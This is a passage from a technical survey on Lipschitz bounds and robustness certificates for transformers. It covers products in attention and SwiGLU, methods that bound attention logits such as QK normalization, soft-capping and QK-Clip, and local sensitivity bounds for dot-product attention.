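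Differences behave the same way. If the inputs change by $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the midpoints between the old and new values, then exactly

$$\Delta z = \bar y\,\Delta x + \bar x\,\Delta y .$$

The largest gain is the length of the midpoint $(\bar x, \bar y)$, which is 14.1 at $(10, 10)$ and 141 at $(100, 100)$. Since the midpoint can be anywhere, a given nonzero change in the inputs can produce any change in the output, so an incremental constraint cannot rule any out.

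### Dot-product attention is not Lipschitz

Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm. Softmax limits the attention weights, but this does not compensate for the product of signals.

Their proof is short when tokens are single numbers and all weight matrices equal 1. The logits are then $s_{ij} = x_i x_j$ and the outputs $o_i = \sum_j p_{ij} x_j$. Suppose that token $i$ is zero. All its logits are zero whatever the other tokens are, so it attends to all $n$ tokens equally. Now move it to a small number $\delta$. Its logit for token $j$ changes by $\delta x_j$, so the logits change by $\delta x$, where $x$ is the vector of all tokens. With $J$ for the softmax Jacobian, the weights change by $\delta Jx$ and the output by $\delta\,x^\top J x$. This quadratic form is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, as in the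 section on softmax. The token also contributes to the average through its own value, which adds $\delta/n$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac1n + \operatorname{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_n) \qquad \text{at } x_i = 0 .$$

The variance has no upper limit. For the tokens $0$, $r$ and $-r$, the entry is $1/3 + 2r^2/3$, which is 67 for $r = 10$ and 6,667 for $r = 100$. The choice of $p$-norm makes no difference, because the input change has length $|\delta|$ in every $p$-norm and the output change is at least as long as its largest coordinate.

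The effect also occurs for finite changes. With $r = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. In a text generator, the zero token has to come last so that it can attend to the other two.

For vector tokens, the covariance matrix replaces the variance, and the same scaling applies. Kim and colleagues assume only that the weight matrices are nonzero, but the theorem also requires that the heads do not cancel. Two heads that are identical except for opposite output matrices would sum to zero, though trained weights will not cancel exactly.

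Biases do not help either. A bias on the keys adds the same number to every logit in a row, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A bias $b$ on the queries only moves the point of uniform attention from $x_i = 0$ to the token whose query is zero. Such a token exists if $W_Q$ has full rank. In the scalar example with $b = 1$, this token is $-1$, and the tokens $-1$, 10 and $-10$ give an entry of 67.2.

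Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect numerically. For attention $f$ with eight heads and random weights, they tried to recover $x$ from $x + c f(x)$ by repeated substitution, a method that must succeed if $cf$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1. With one token at zero and the others random, the method failed for dot-product attention at $c = 0.5$, $0.7$ and $0.9$. In a separate test, they used an optimizer to maximize the norm of the Jacobian, and the norm diverged. They proposed a variant of attention based on distances instead of dot products.

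### Products on a bounded region

On a bounded region, useful constraints do exist. If $|x|$ and $|y|$ are at most $R$, so are the midpoints, and therefore

$$\Delta z^2 \le 2R^2(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2) .$$

The constant $\sqrt2 R$ is sharp but treats the two factors alike. When they have different limits, $|x| \le X$ and $|y| \le Y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a whole family of constraints:

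$$\Delta z^2 \le \mu\,\Delta x^2 + \nu\,\Delta y^2 \qquad \text{whenever} \qquad \frac{Y^2}{\mu} + \frac{X^2}{\nu} \le 1 .$$

Suppose $x$ is an attention weight, at most 1, and $y$ is a coordinate of a value vector, at most 100. If $\mu = \nu$, both must be at least 10,001. Choosing $\mu = 20{,}000$ and $\nu = 2$ instead makes the constraint about twice as loose for changes in the weight but about 5,000 times tighter for changes in the value. The set of allowed pairs $(\mu, \nu)$ is convex, so a semidefinite solver can search over it.

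If the signals stay close to known values $x_0$ and $y_0$, it is better to separate out the linear part. With both factors within $h$ of these values,

$$(\Delta z - y_0\,\Delta x - x_0\,\Delta y)^2 \le 2h^2(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2) .$$

Suppose $x_0 = y_0 = 10$ and $h = 0.1$, and $x$ rises by as much as $y$ falls. The two linear effects cancel, and this constraint limits $|\Delta z|$ to $0.2\,|\Delta x|$. The plain bound for $R = 10.1$ does not account for the cancellation and allows $20.2\,|\Delta x|$.

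### Exact equalities in problems with a constant term

Verification problems allow a more direct description of the product $z = xy$. The method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, now known as DeepSDP, checks whether a network's outputs stay in a safe set when its inputs come from a given set. Its quadratic forms act on the vector $(1, x)$ instead of $x$. The constant 1 fixes the scale, so the argument with $(1,1,5)$ and $(5,5,25)$ no longer applies. Now $1 \cdot z - xy = 0$ is a quadratic equality, and the solver can give it a multiplier of either sign.

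Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe ReLU exactly in a similar way. For input $x$, the output $\varphi$ is the only number that satisfies $\varphi(\varphi - x) = 0$, $\varphi \ge 0$ and $\varphi \ge x$. The semidefinite program can still give an inexact answer, because it replaces each product of two variables with a new matrix entry. The answer is exact only if some optimal matrix has rank one. Azuma and colleagues prove that this happens for certain single-layer ReLU networks, and note that DeepSDP is in general less accurate than other verifiers.

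When $x$ and $y$ both lie between $-R$ and $R$, the true product at $x = y = 0$ is 0, but the relaxation allows every value from $-R^2$ to $R^2$. It allows $R^2$, for example, because an equal mixture of the corners $(R, R)$ and $(-R, -R)$ has average inputs of 0 and an average product of $R^2$. For a box of half-width $h$ around any center, the error is at most $h^2$, or 0.01 for $h = 0.1$, so the relaxation is accurate on small boxes.

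The equality does not hold for differences. Subtracting two copies of it cancels the constant 1 and gives $\Delta z = \bar y\,\Delta x + \bar x\,\Delta y$, whose coefficients are unknown. Putting both inputs, both outputs and the constant into one problem can bound how far the output moves over a set of perturbations, but it cannot prove a Lipschitz bound with constant multipliers. When the two inputs coincide, both sides of the Lipschitz inequality are zero, so the proof can have no slack there. The box constraints do have slack at such points inside the box, so their multipliers must be zero, and without the box the product has no finite gain.

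### Energy conservation in fluid mechanics

Researchers in fluid mechanics face the same difficulty, since the equations of an incompressible flow contain products of velocities. Kalur, Seiler and Hemati (2020), in *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, write such a flow as

$$\dot x = Ax + N(x), \qquad x^\top N(x) = 0 \ \text{ for all } x ,$$

where $N$ collects the products. The equality means that the products move energy between parts of the flow without creating or destroying any. The energy $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ therefore changes at the rate $x^\top A x$. If this is always negative, the flow returns to rest from any starting point, however large $N(x)$ becomes on the way. So stability does not require the products to have a finite gain.

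The equality is quadratic in $x$ and $N(x)$ and holds for every $x$, which is possible because it links several products. For example, the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, contains the products $z_2 = -x_1x_3$ and $z_3 = x_1x_2$. Each product can take any value, but $x_2z_2 + x_3z_3$ is always zero.

Kalur and colleagues tested the approach on a four-variable model of how a shear flow becomes turbulent. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity, and flows become turbulent when it is high. With one standard set of parameters, the equality alone was enough to prove stability from every starting point up to a Reynolds number of 20, the threshold already known for this model. However, the energy function in the proof has to be a multiple of $\|x\|^2$, because no other choice makes the contribution of $N$ vanish.

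*Trapping Regions for Quadratic Systems with Generalized Lossless Nonlinearities* (Bhattacharjee, Liao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this by looking for a matrix $S$ with $x^\top S N(x) = 0$ for all $x$. The condition is linear in $S$, so a solver can search for a suitable $S$, which then defines the energy. The paper's certificates prove that every trajectory eventually enters a certain ellipsoid and stays there.

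Bounding each trajectory does not keep nearby trajectories close. Trajectories of the Lorenz system stay bounded, but neighboring ones separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the region allows. The conservation law does not hold for the difference between two states because the change in $N$ between them depends on their midpoint.

Above the threshold, Kalur and colleagues add local constraints. If the state stays in a ball of radius $R$, a product $z_i = x^\top Q_i x$ satisfies $z_i^2 \le \rho_i^2 R^2\|x\|^2$, where $\rho_i$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $Q_i$. *Estimating Regions of Attraction for Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints* (Kalur, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ball with an ellipsoid fitted to the energy function. On the four-variable model, this makes the provably safe ball of starting points about 3.4 times larger in radius. The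 ball is still smaller, by an average factor of about 2.5, than the one from sum-of-squares optimization, which uses the full polynomial equations. For a model with nine variables, the factor is 6.1. These two models suggest, but do not establish, that the loss from replacing products with separate bounds can grow with the number of products.

Part of the looseness comes from directions in which the product is zero. On the unit disc, the constraint of Kalur and colleagues for $z = x_1x_2$ is $z^2 \le \tfrac14(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. This is tight at the edge of the disc when $x_1 = \pm x_2$, but it still allows a nonzero product when $x_1 = 0$. *Quadratic Constraints for Local Stability Analysis of Quadratic Systems* (Liao, Hemati and Seiler, 2022) adds $z^2 \le x_1^2$ and $z^2 \le x_2^2$, which force the product to zero when either factor is zero. These two constraints do not hold for differences,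 since changing $x_2$ alone can change the product even though $\Delta x_1 = 0$.

### Does attention conserve anything?

Attention does not conserve energy in this sense. Let $V = W_OW_V$, so a single head outputs $o_i = \sum_j p_{ij}Vx_j$, and suppose that some matrix $S$ satisfies $\sum_i x_i^\top S o_i = 0$ for all token sequences. With one token, $o_1 = Vx_1$, so $x^\top SVx = 0$ for every $x$, and $K = SV$ must be antisymmetric. With two tokens and causal masking, the terms in which a token attends to itself are therefore zero, which leaves only $p_{21}\,x_2^\top K x_1$. This must be zero for all $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $p_{21}$ is positive, so $K = 0$. Attention therefore conserves such an energy only when $SV = 0$, which makes $So_i = 0$ for every output.

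Without the causal restriction, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{i<j} (p_{ij} - p_{ji})\,x_i^\top K x_j ,$$

which vanishes if token $i$ attends to token $j$ exactly as much as $j$ attends to $i$. Softmax weights generally lack this symmetry, because it normalizes each row separately. Hoover and colleagues obtain a decreasing energy in their Energy Transformer only by designing the whole block around it.

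What attention does have is an averaging property. Each output is a weighted average of the values, so it lies in their convex hull, as Kim and colleagues point out, and is never longer than the longest value. Summed over tokens, this gives a global quadratic constraint:

$$\sum_i \Big\|\sum_j p_{ij}v_j\Big\|^2 \le n \sum_j \|v_j\|^2 .$$

Attention therefore has a finite gain when we measure input and output from zero, even though it has no finite gain when we measure the differences between two arbitrary inputs and between their outputs. In the example with tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, the first output changes 67 times as fast as its token but always stays between $-10$ and $10$.

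The factor $n$ is necessary. If 4,096 tokens all attend almost entirely to one token whose value vector is much longer than the others, the total energy of the outputs is nearly 4,096 times that of the values. The energy could not increase if the columns of the weight matrix also summed to 1. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) uses attention with this property to obtain a Lipschitz block. The property is too restrictive for a text generator, where tokens cannot attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first column already sums to 1 and the second token must also attend only to itself. The same holds for every later token, so the weight matrix is the identity and no information passes between tokens.

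### Gated feed-forward units

The feed-forward part of most current models also multiplies two signals. In SwiGLU, a SiLU gate multiplies a linear signal, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, attention layers aside, but gated units are also an exception.

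In the scalar case with unit weights, SwiGLU computes $x\,\text{SiLU}(x)$, which is close to $x^2$ for large positive $x$. At $x = 10$ the output is 100 and the slope 20, and at $x = 100$ they are 10,000 and 200. For vectors, write $g = W_{\text{gate}}u$ for the gate inputs and $h = W_{\text{up}}u$ for the signals. The Jacobian, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) also derives, is

$$W_{\text{down}}\big[\operatorname{diag}(\text{SiLU}(g))\,W_{\text{up}} + \operatorname{diag}(h \odot \text{SiLU}'(g))\,W_{\text{gate}}\big] .$$

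Both terms grow with the input. *Hista and Numca* (2026) shows that SwiGLU has a finite local Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set, because its Jacobian is continuous and therefore bounded there. This argument does not give the constant's value, and Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful.

An explicit bound follows from the size of the rows. If $\|u\| \le \rho$, each gate input is at most $\rho$ times the norm of its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, and each signal is at most $\rho$ times the norm of its row of $W_{\text{up}}$. Let $r_{\text{gate}}$ and $r_{\text{up}}$ be the largest row norms. Since $|\text{SiLU}(g)| \le |g|$ and the slope of SiLU is at most about 1.1,

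$$L \le \rho\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|\,\big(r_{\text{gate}}\|W_{\text{up}}\| + 1.1\,r_{\text{up}}\|W_{\text{gate}}\|\big) .$$

Pethick likewise finds that the constant depends on products of row norms and spectral norms, and limits both norms of both matrices during training. The two matrices hold 44% of the parameters of a standard decoder-only transformer, excluding embeddings. Pethick also finds that this bound needs normalization before the layer to supply the limit $\rho$.

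An example layer has width 1,024 and 3,072 gated units. Every matrix has spectral norm 1, and every row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ has norm 0.577. RMSNorm limits $\rho$ to 32, so the bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant is 39. Using only spectral norms would give a bound of 67. A layer with the same norms but no gate, which applies SiLU to a single linear map, would have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.1.

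Measurements show large gains in trained models too. In *Chaos in reason*, the Jacobian of the feed-forward part has a spectral norm above 1 in every layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the extremely large activations of Llama 2 7B mainly to its SwiGLU layers. For the tokens with these activations, SiLU acts almost like the identity, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic form $u^\top U_k u$. Only a few coordinates have a large matrix $U_k$, which explains why the extreme values appear in so few channels. A certificate cannot deal with these values by capping those channels alone, because the input directions that the forms amplify most have only 3.1% of their squared length there, as measured in *Which the Eye Fears* (2026).

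A bounded gate stops the output from growing quadratically, but the gain still grows with the signal the gate multiplies. If a sigmoid gate with input 0 multiplies a signal of 100, a small change in the gate's input changes the output by 25 times as much. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, a gate that rises to a peak and then decays to zero. MemGLU's gain also grows with the signal. Suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models made them worse at both sizes tested, so one cannot simply bound the gate after training. Some models also gate the output of attention. If that gate is a sigmoid, Pethick needs to limit only the row norms, because the signal the gate multiplies already has bounded length.

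The table compares how the products grow when all weights are 1 and the signals have size $R$. The examples use two factors of $R$ for the logit, values $R$ and $-R$ with equal logits for the weighted value, and tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$ for attention as a whole:

| Operation | Output grows like | Gain grows like | Gain at $R = 10$ | Gain at $R = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query times key | $R^2$ | $R$ | 14 | 141 |
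| Attention weight times value, as a function of the logits | $R$ | $R$ | 7 | 71 |
| Attention as a whole, as a function of the tokens | $R$ | $R^2$ | 67 | 6,667 |
| SwiGLU | $R^2$ | $R$ | 20 | 200 |

Although SwiGLU produces larger outputs, attention has a larger gain because a change in a token passes through two products in a row. The query-key product multiplies the change by the size of the keys, and the weighted sum then multiplies the result by the spread of the values.

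Normalization limits $R$ to $\sqrt d$, or 91 for a width of 8,192. The upper bound on SwiGLU's gain then includes a factor of 91. For attention with a head dimension of 128, the bound for a change in one token's query includes a factor of $8{,}192/\sqrt{128}$, or 724. The norms of the weight matrices multiply both factors. For attention, these include the norm of $W_K^\top W_Q$, which also determines how large the logits can become.

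## Bounding the attention logits

Normalization before attention limits the logits. At a width of 8,192 and a head dimension of 128, no logit exceeds 724 times the norm of $W_K^\top W_Q$. But the weights can grow during training, and *QUEST* (2026) describes how that growth reinforces itself. When a token is useful, training lengthens its key, which raises its logits for many queries, and long keys in turn increase the norms of related queries. Attention can then collapse onto a few tokens and destabilize training. Not all of the methods developers use to restrain the logits give a limit that holds for every input.

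### QK normalization

The most common method applies RMSNorm to each query and key before their product. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write it with learned gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$:

$$\hat q = \frac{\gamma_q \odot q}{\sqrt{\|q\|^2/d_h + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{\gamma_k \odot k}{\sqrt{\|k\|^2/d_h + \epsilon}}, \qquad s = \frac{\hat q^\top \hat k}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

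Before the gains, both vectors are shorter than $\sqrt{d_h}$, so

$$|s| \le \sqrt{d_h}\,\max|\gamma_q|\,\max|\gamma_k| .$$

With a head dimension of 128 and gains of 1, the limit is 11.3. Han and colleagues estimate the length of $\hat q$ as $\|\gamma_q\|$, which is reasonable for typical queries. A certificate must use the largest gain instead, because a query can lie almost entirely along the coordinate with that gain.

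This limit holds for every input after training, but nothing stops the gains from growing during it. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables, the learned gains kept growing in one layer while the loss barely moved, and the gradient norm rose only later. The developers removed the gains from the released model, which keeps one learned coefficient per head for scaling with length.

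The limit also depends on which numbers are normalized together. OLMo 3 normalizes the queries of all heads in a layer together, and likewise the keys. One head can then hold nearly the whole length, so with $H$ heads the limit is $H$ times higher than with per-head normalization, or 362 for 32 heads of dimension 128. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) found that a few heads dominated and logits kept growing under this scheme when training used Muon, an optimizer that updates whole weight matrices. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

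### Soft-capping and limits on the weights

Soft-capping replaces each logit $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, which lies between $-c$ and $c$. Google's Gemma 2 used $c = 50$ in 2024, and Gemma 3 replaced the cap with QK normalization a year later. The cap's slope lies in $[0,1]$, so it adds an ordinary slope restriction to the certificate.

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) describes spectral reparameterization, which replaces each weight matrix with a learned scalar times a matrix whose largest singular value is 1. If the inputs have length at most $\sqrt d$, the logits are at most $d/\sqrt{d_h}$ times the product of the query and key scalars. This bound is guaranteed for the trained model, but the scalars can grow during training, as can the gains in QK normalization.

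QK-Clip gives no such guarantee. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to train a trillion-parameter model. The method records each head's largest logit $S_{\max}$ on the current training batch. If $S_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\tau/S_{\max}}$ after the optimizer step. The rule differs slightly for the part of the key that heads share. In a smaller test model trained without clipping, logits passed 1,000. In Kimi K2, with $\tau = 100$, the largest logit quickly reached 100 and settled lower only after about 30% of training.

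The threshold applies only to text in the batch, and only from the next step on. Other text can produce larger logits. The rule also does not limit large negative logits, although softmax depends on the differences between logits, not their maximum. The method can fail even on training data. When Han and colleagues trained a small model with QK-Clip at a deliberately high learning rate, the largest logit grew rapidly until training broke down at step 884. Anson and Aitchison also found QK-Clip unstable at their highest learning rate. Their method adjusts the learning rates of the query and key weights to limit how fast the logits change, but does not bound the size of the logits.

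*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses a stricter form of clipping. It multiplies the length of the longest query by that of the longest key, divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, compares the result with the threshold, and rescales the queries and keys themselves. A model that did this on every forward pass would have a guaranteed limit on its attention logits. In a text generator, however, the scale must not depend on later tokens.

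Bai and colleagues rejected QK normalization because their attention layer saves memory by never storing full keys. Han and colleagues show that such a layer can still use QK normalization if it stores one extra number per token and group of heads. In their models with 400 million parameters, QK normalization averaged 46.3 across eight tasks, against 44.8 for QK-Clip. In a speed test on a single attention layer as wide as those of DeepSeek-V3, QK normalization slowed generation by less than 2%.

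| Method | Limit on the logits | Where the limit holds | Open-weight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization per head | $\sqrt{d_h}$ times the largest gains | every input | Qwen3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V4 |
| QK normalization across heads | $H$ times as high | every input | OLMo 3 |
| Soft-capping | the cap, 50 in Gemma 2 | every input | Gemma 2 |
| Spectral reparameterization | $d/\sqrt{d_h}$ times the learned scalars | every normalized input | – |
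| QK-Clip | none proven; threshold 100 in Kimi K2 | – | Kimi K2 |

### Temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ divides any existing bound by $T$, but does not bound logits that were unbounded. Training can also undo the scaling, because doubling the query weights exactly cancels a doubling of the temperature.

Emadi computes how sensitive softmax is at a given temperature. Let $p(S)$ be the total weight of a set $S$ of tokens, and define

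$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,\big(1 - p(S)\big) .$$

If no logit changes by more than a small $\varepsilon$, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most $\theta(p)\,\varepsilon/T$. Raising every logit in $S$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowering all the others by $\varepsilon$ reaches this bound. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, the bound is a local refinement of $\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \|\Delta s\|_\infty$, which is used for the sign-vector constraints.

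$\theta$ can equal 1 even when attention is not uniform. For example, the weights $(0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1)$ give $\theta = 1$ because two of them add up to one half. $\theta$ is small only when one token dominates, such as 0.04 when a token has weight 0.99. Emadi found that $\theta$ stayed at about 1 throughout the training of a language model with 774 million parameters.

Emadi predicts from this that temperature warmup, which starts training at a high temperature and then lowers it, should stabilize training as effectively as the usual learning-rate warmup. It would damp only the path through the attention logits, so the feed-forward layers could learn at full speed. Emadi did not test the prediction. Even if it is correct, temperature warmup would not directly improve a certificate for the finished model, which runs at the final temperature.

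### What bounded logits do to the softmax constraint

Suppose that all $n$ logits in a row lie in $[-c, c]$. Let $m$ and $M$ be the smallest and largest weights that softmax can then produce, and let $v$ be a direction whose entries sum to zero. The variance formula gives

$$v^\top J v \le \sum_i p_i v_i^2 \le M\|v\|^2 .$$

The lower bound follows from writing the variance as the minimum of $\sum_i p_i(v_i - a)^2$ over all numbers $a$. For every $a$, this sum is at least $m\sum_i (v_i - a)^2$, which is at least $m\|v\|^2$ because the entries of $v$ have mean zero. So the slopes of softmax on zero-sum directions lie in $[m, M]$.

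A token gets the largest weight when its logit is $c$ and all others are $-c$, and the smallest in the reverse case:

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-2c}} \le \frac{e^{2c}}{n}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{2c}} \ge \frac{e^{-2c}}{n} .$$

The box of allowed logits is convex, so the straight line between two inputs stays inside it and the slopes carry over to finite changes. With $\Pi$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean,

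$$(\Delta p - m\,\Pi\Delta s)^\top(\Delta p - M\,\Pi\Delta s) \le 0 .$$

The lower slope is now positive, which is possible only because $\Pi$ removes the common shift of all logits.

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the bound $e^{2c}/n$ is 0.0074, about 68 times smaller than the global constant of $1/2$. For $c = 10$ it is about 485,000, so the global constant is better and bounding the logits does not improve the certificate. The exact $M$ falls below $1/2$ only if $n > 1 + e^{2c}$. For 1,000 tokens, this requires $c$ below 3.45. For $c = 11.3$, the limit from QK normalization, it requires a context of 6.7 billion tokens, and for $c = 50$, Gemma 2's cap, more than $10^{43}$. In a text generator, the row for position $i$ has only $i$ logits, so bounding them helps least in the early rows.

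A much tighter softmax constraint rules out sharply focused attention, because the upper slope $M$ is the largest weight that a token can receive. With $c = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, no token can get more than 0.73% of the attention, so the head cannot copy information from a single earlier token, which is one purpose of attention.

The improvement also depends on which logits change. Bounding the logits hardly affects $\theta$. If no weight exceeds $M$ and we add tokens to a set one at a time until their total weight passes $1/2$, either the last total or the one before it is within $M/2$ of $1/2$, so $\theta \ge 1 - M^2$. For $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is above 0.9999. A new query can change all the logits in its row at once, so the small Euclidean constant does not by itself limit how much the output changes. For example, if half the tokens have keys and values of $+1$ and the other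 half have $-1$, the output at equal attention changes as fast as the query, however long the row is.

By contrast, changing one key changes only one logit in the row. If $M \le 1/2$ and the values have length at most $R$, the output changes by at most $2M(1-M)R$ times the change in that logit. In the same example, bounding the logits reduces this factor from $0.5R$ to $0.015R$, which limits the influence of any single earlier token.

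### Comparison with published spread bounds

Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, use the spread $\delta$, the gap between the largest and smallest logit in a row. It is at most $2c$ when the logits lie in $[-c, c]$. Their lemma, adapted from earlier work, reads

$$\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \frac{e^\delta}{n}\,\|\Delta s\|_1 .$$

This has the same exponential as the bound on $M$, but the constant is too small. If one of ten equal logits is raised by 0.1, the absolute changes in the weights add up to 0.0187, but the lemma's bound is 0.0111. *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster* (2026) gives $2e^\delta/n$, which is correct because each column of the softmax Jacobian has absolute sum $2p_i(1-p_i)$.

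Ram and colleagues then bound attention as a whole, measuring a change by summing the lengths of the token changes. One token can affect all $n$ rows, so the factor $1/n$ cancels and $e^\delta$ remains. With $\delta = 22.6$, the largest spread under QK normalization with gains of 1, $e^\delta$ is 6.7 billion.

*Trade-Adaptive Aggregation of Probabilistic Financial Forecasts* (Chen, Magauin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for prediction markets that set prices by softmax. If the logits change by a vector with spread $\delta$, the variance $v^\top J v$ changes by a factor between $e^{-2\delta}$ and $e^{2\delta}$. Starting from equal logits, this gives an upper slope of $e^{4c}/n$ on the box, or 0.055 for $c = 1$ and 1,000 tokens. The exponent can be halved because each weight changes by a factor between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^\delta$, and so does the variance, by the same minimum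 formula as before. This gives $e^{2c}/n$ again. The bound on the change in variance also applies when starting from a sharply focused row, where the variance is already small.

### Why bounded logits are not enough

Soft-capping does not change the gain in the earlier example with the scalar tokens $0$, $r$ and $-r$. All logits of the first token are zero, where the cap has slope 1, so the gain is still 67 for $r = 10$ and still grows with $r^2$. Soft-capped attention therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, although its logits never exceed the cap.

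QK normalization makes this example worse for moderate $r$. The keys become $0$, $1$ and $-1$, but the query is zero, where normalization has its maximum gain of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, as in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, the gain is

$$\frac13 + \frac{2r}{3\sqrt\epsilon} ,$$

or 6,667 for $r = 10$. It grows with $r$ instead of $r^2$, so it drops below the gain of plain attention only for $r$ above 1,000. It still has no upper limit, because the values $r$ and $-r$ are unbounded.

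Normalizing the input of attention bounds the values but does not keep queries away from zero. The query matrix of a head maps 8,192 numbers to 128, so it sends a subspace of at least 8,064 dimensions to zero. Some normalized inputs therefore have a zero query whatever the weights are. *ROAD* (2026), which uses cosine attention with a limited temperature in adversarial training, states that its Lipschitz bound holds only on a convex set where every query and key is longer than some $\rho > 0$ before normalization.

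*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) bounds the values in the same step as the keys, because each stored vector serves as both and the model applies RMSNorm to it just before attention. The developers therefore didn't need QK-Clip. But some of the model's layers attend only to the stored vectors with the highest scores. When two vectors tie for the last place, an arbitrarily small change can swap one for the other and make the output jump, so no finite gain bounds the jump, however small the logits are.

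### Evidence from trained models

The evidence that these methods make a model easier to certify is weak. In Nair's measurements, the largest softmax gains came close to the worst case of $1/2$ both in Qwen3-8B, which uses QK normalization, and in GPT-2, which does not. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results give no sign that QK normalization lowers the largest gain in practice.

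Limiting the weights has at least produced certified Lipschitz bounds. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025) capped the norms of all weight matrices throughout training and did not need layer normalization, QK normalization or soft-capping. Their 145-million-parameter model with a certified Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy raised the certified constant to $10^{264}$.

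On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was nevertheless only 160, much smaller than its certificate suggests, while the baseline's reached 148,480. Controlling the weights can thus keep activations small on ordinary text without giving a useful worst-case bound. Newhouse and colleagues also note that the official code of LipsFormer, the Lipschitz transformer of Qi and colleagues, appears to set $\epsilon = 0$ in its QK normalization, which may make a Lipschitz bound impossible. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

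## Local bounds for attention around a given input

A local certificate covers only inputs near one prompt or image, so it can use the attention weights and values that the model computes there. A certificate for all inputs must also cover many that no user will ever enter.

### What a local certificate promises

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors of the given input, and let $\|\cdot\|_F$ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every $X'$ with $\|X' - X\|_F \le \varepsilon$. The answer is the class with the highest score or, in a language model, the most likely next token. The certificate shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that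 are classified correctly and certified at a stated radius. For text, the perturbation usually changes the embedding vectors, so the certificate covers a swapped word only if the new word's embedding lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original word's embedding.

A valid local bound needs the largest Jacobian norm over the whole neighborhood of $X$, because the norm can be small at $X$ and much larger nearby. Suppose a scalar query $q$ attends to two tokens, one with key and value $10$ and the other with key and value $-10$. The output is $10\tanh(10q)$. At $q = 0.5$ the Jacobian norm is about 0.018, so a linear estimate predicts that moving $q$ by 0.5 changes the output by about 0.009. Moving $q$ to 0 actually changes the output by about 10, because the Jacobian norm rises to 100 as $q$ approaches 0.

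That largest norm is a local Lipschitz constant, which is more than a certificate requires. It limits the difference between any two points of the neighborhood, while the certificate only concerns differences from $X$. In the example, the local constant of 100 allows the output to change by 50, five times the true maximum. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, bound the deviation from $X$ directly. They look for a number $\delta(X, \varepsilon)$ with

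$$\|F(X') - F(X)\|_F \le \delta(X, \varepsilon) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|X' - X\|_F \le \varepsilon .$$

If $F$ is the whole classifier and its top score leads the runner-up by more than $\sqrt2\,\delta(X,\varepsilon)$, the prediction cannot change.

### A sensitivity theorem for dot-product attention

For head $l$, let $A_l$ be the matrix that produces the logits, $s_{ij} = x_i^\top A_l x_j$, with the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ included. Let $P_l(X)$ be the matrix of attention weights and $B_l$ the product of the value and output matrices. The layer is

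$$F(X) = HX + \sum_l P_l(X)\,X B_l ,$$

where $H$ is the identity if there is a residual connection and zero otherwise. With $\Delta = X' - X$, the change in the output splits into two parts:

$$F(X') - F(X) = \Big[H\Delta + \sum_l P_l(X)\,\Delta B_l\Big] + \sum_l \big(P_l(X') - P_l(X)\big)X' B_l .$$

The bracket keeps the attention weights fixed, so it is linear in $\Delta$. Its largest possible length is exactly $\zeta(X)\,\varepsilon$, with

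$$\zeta(X) = \Big\| H \otimes I + \sum_l P_l(X) \otimes B_l^\top \Big\| .$$

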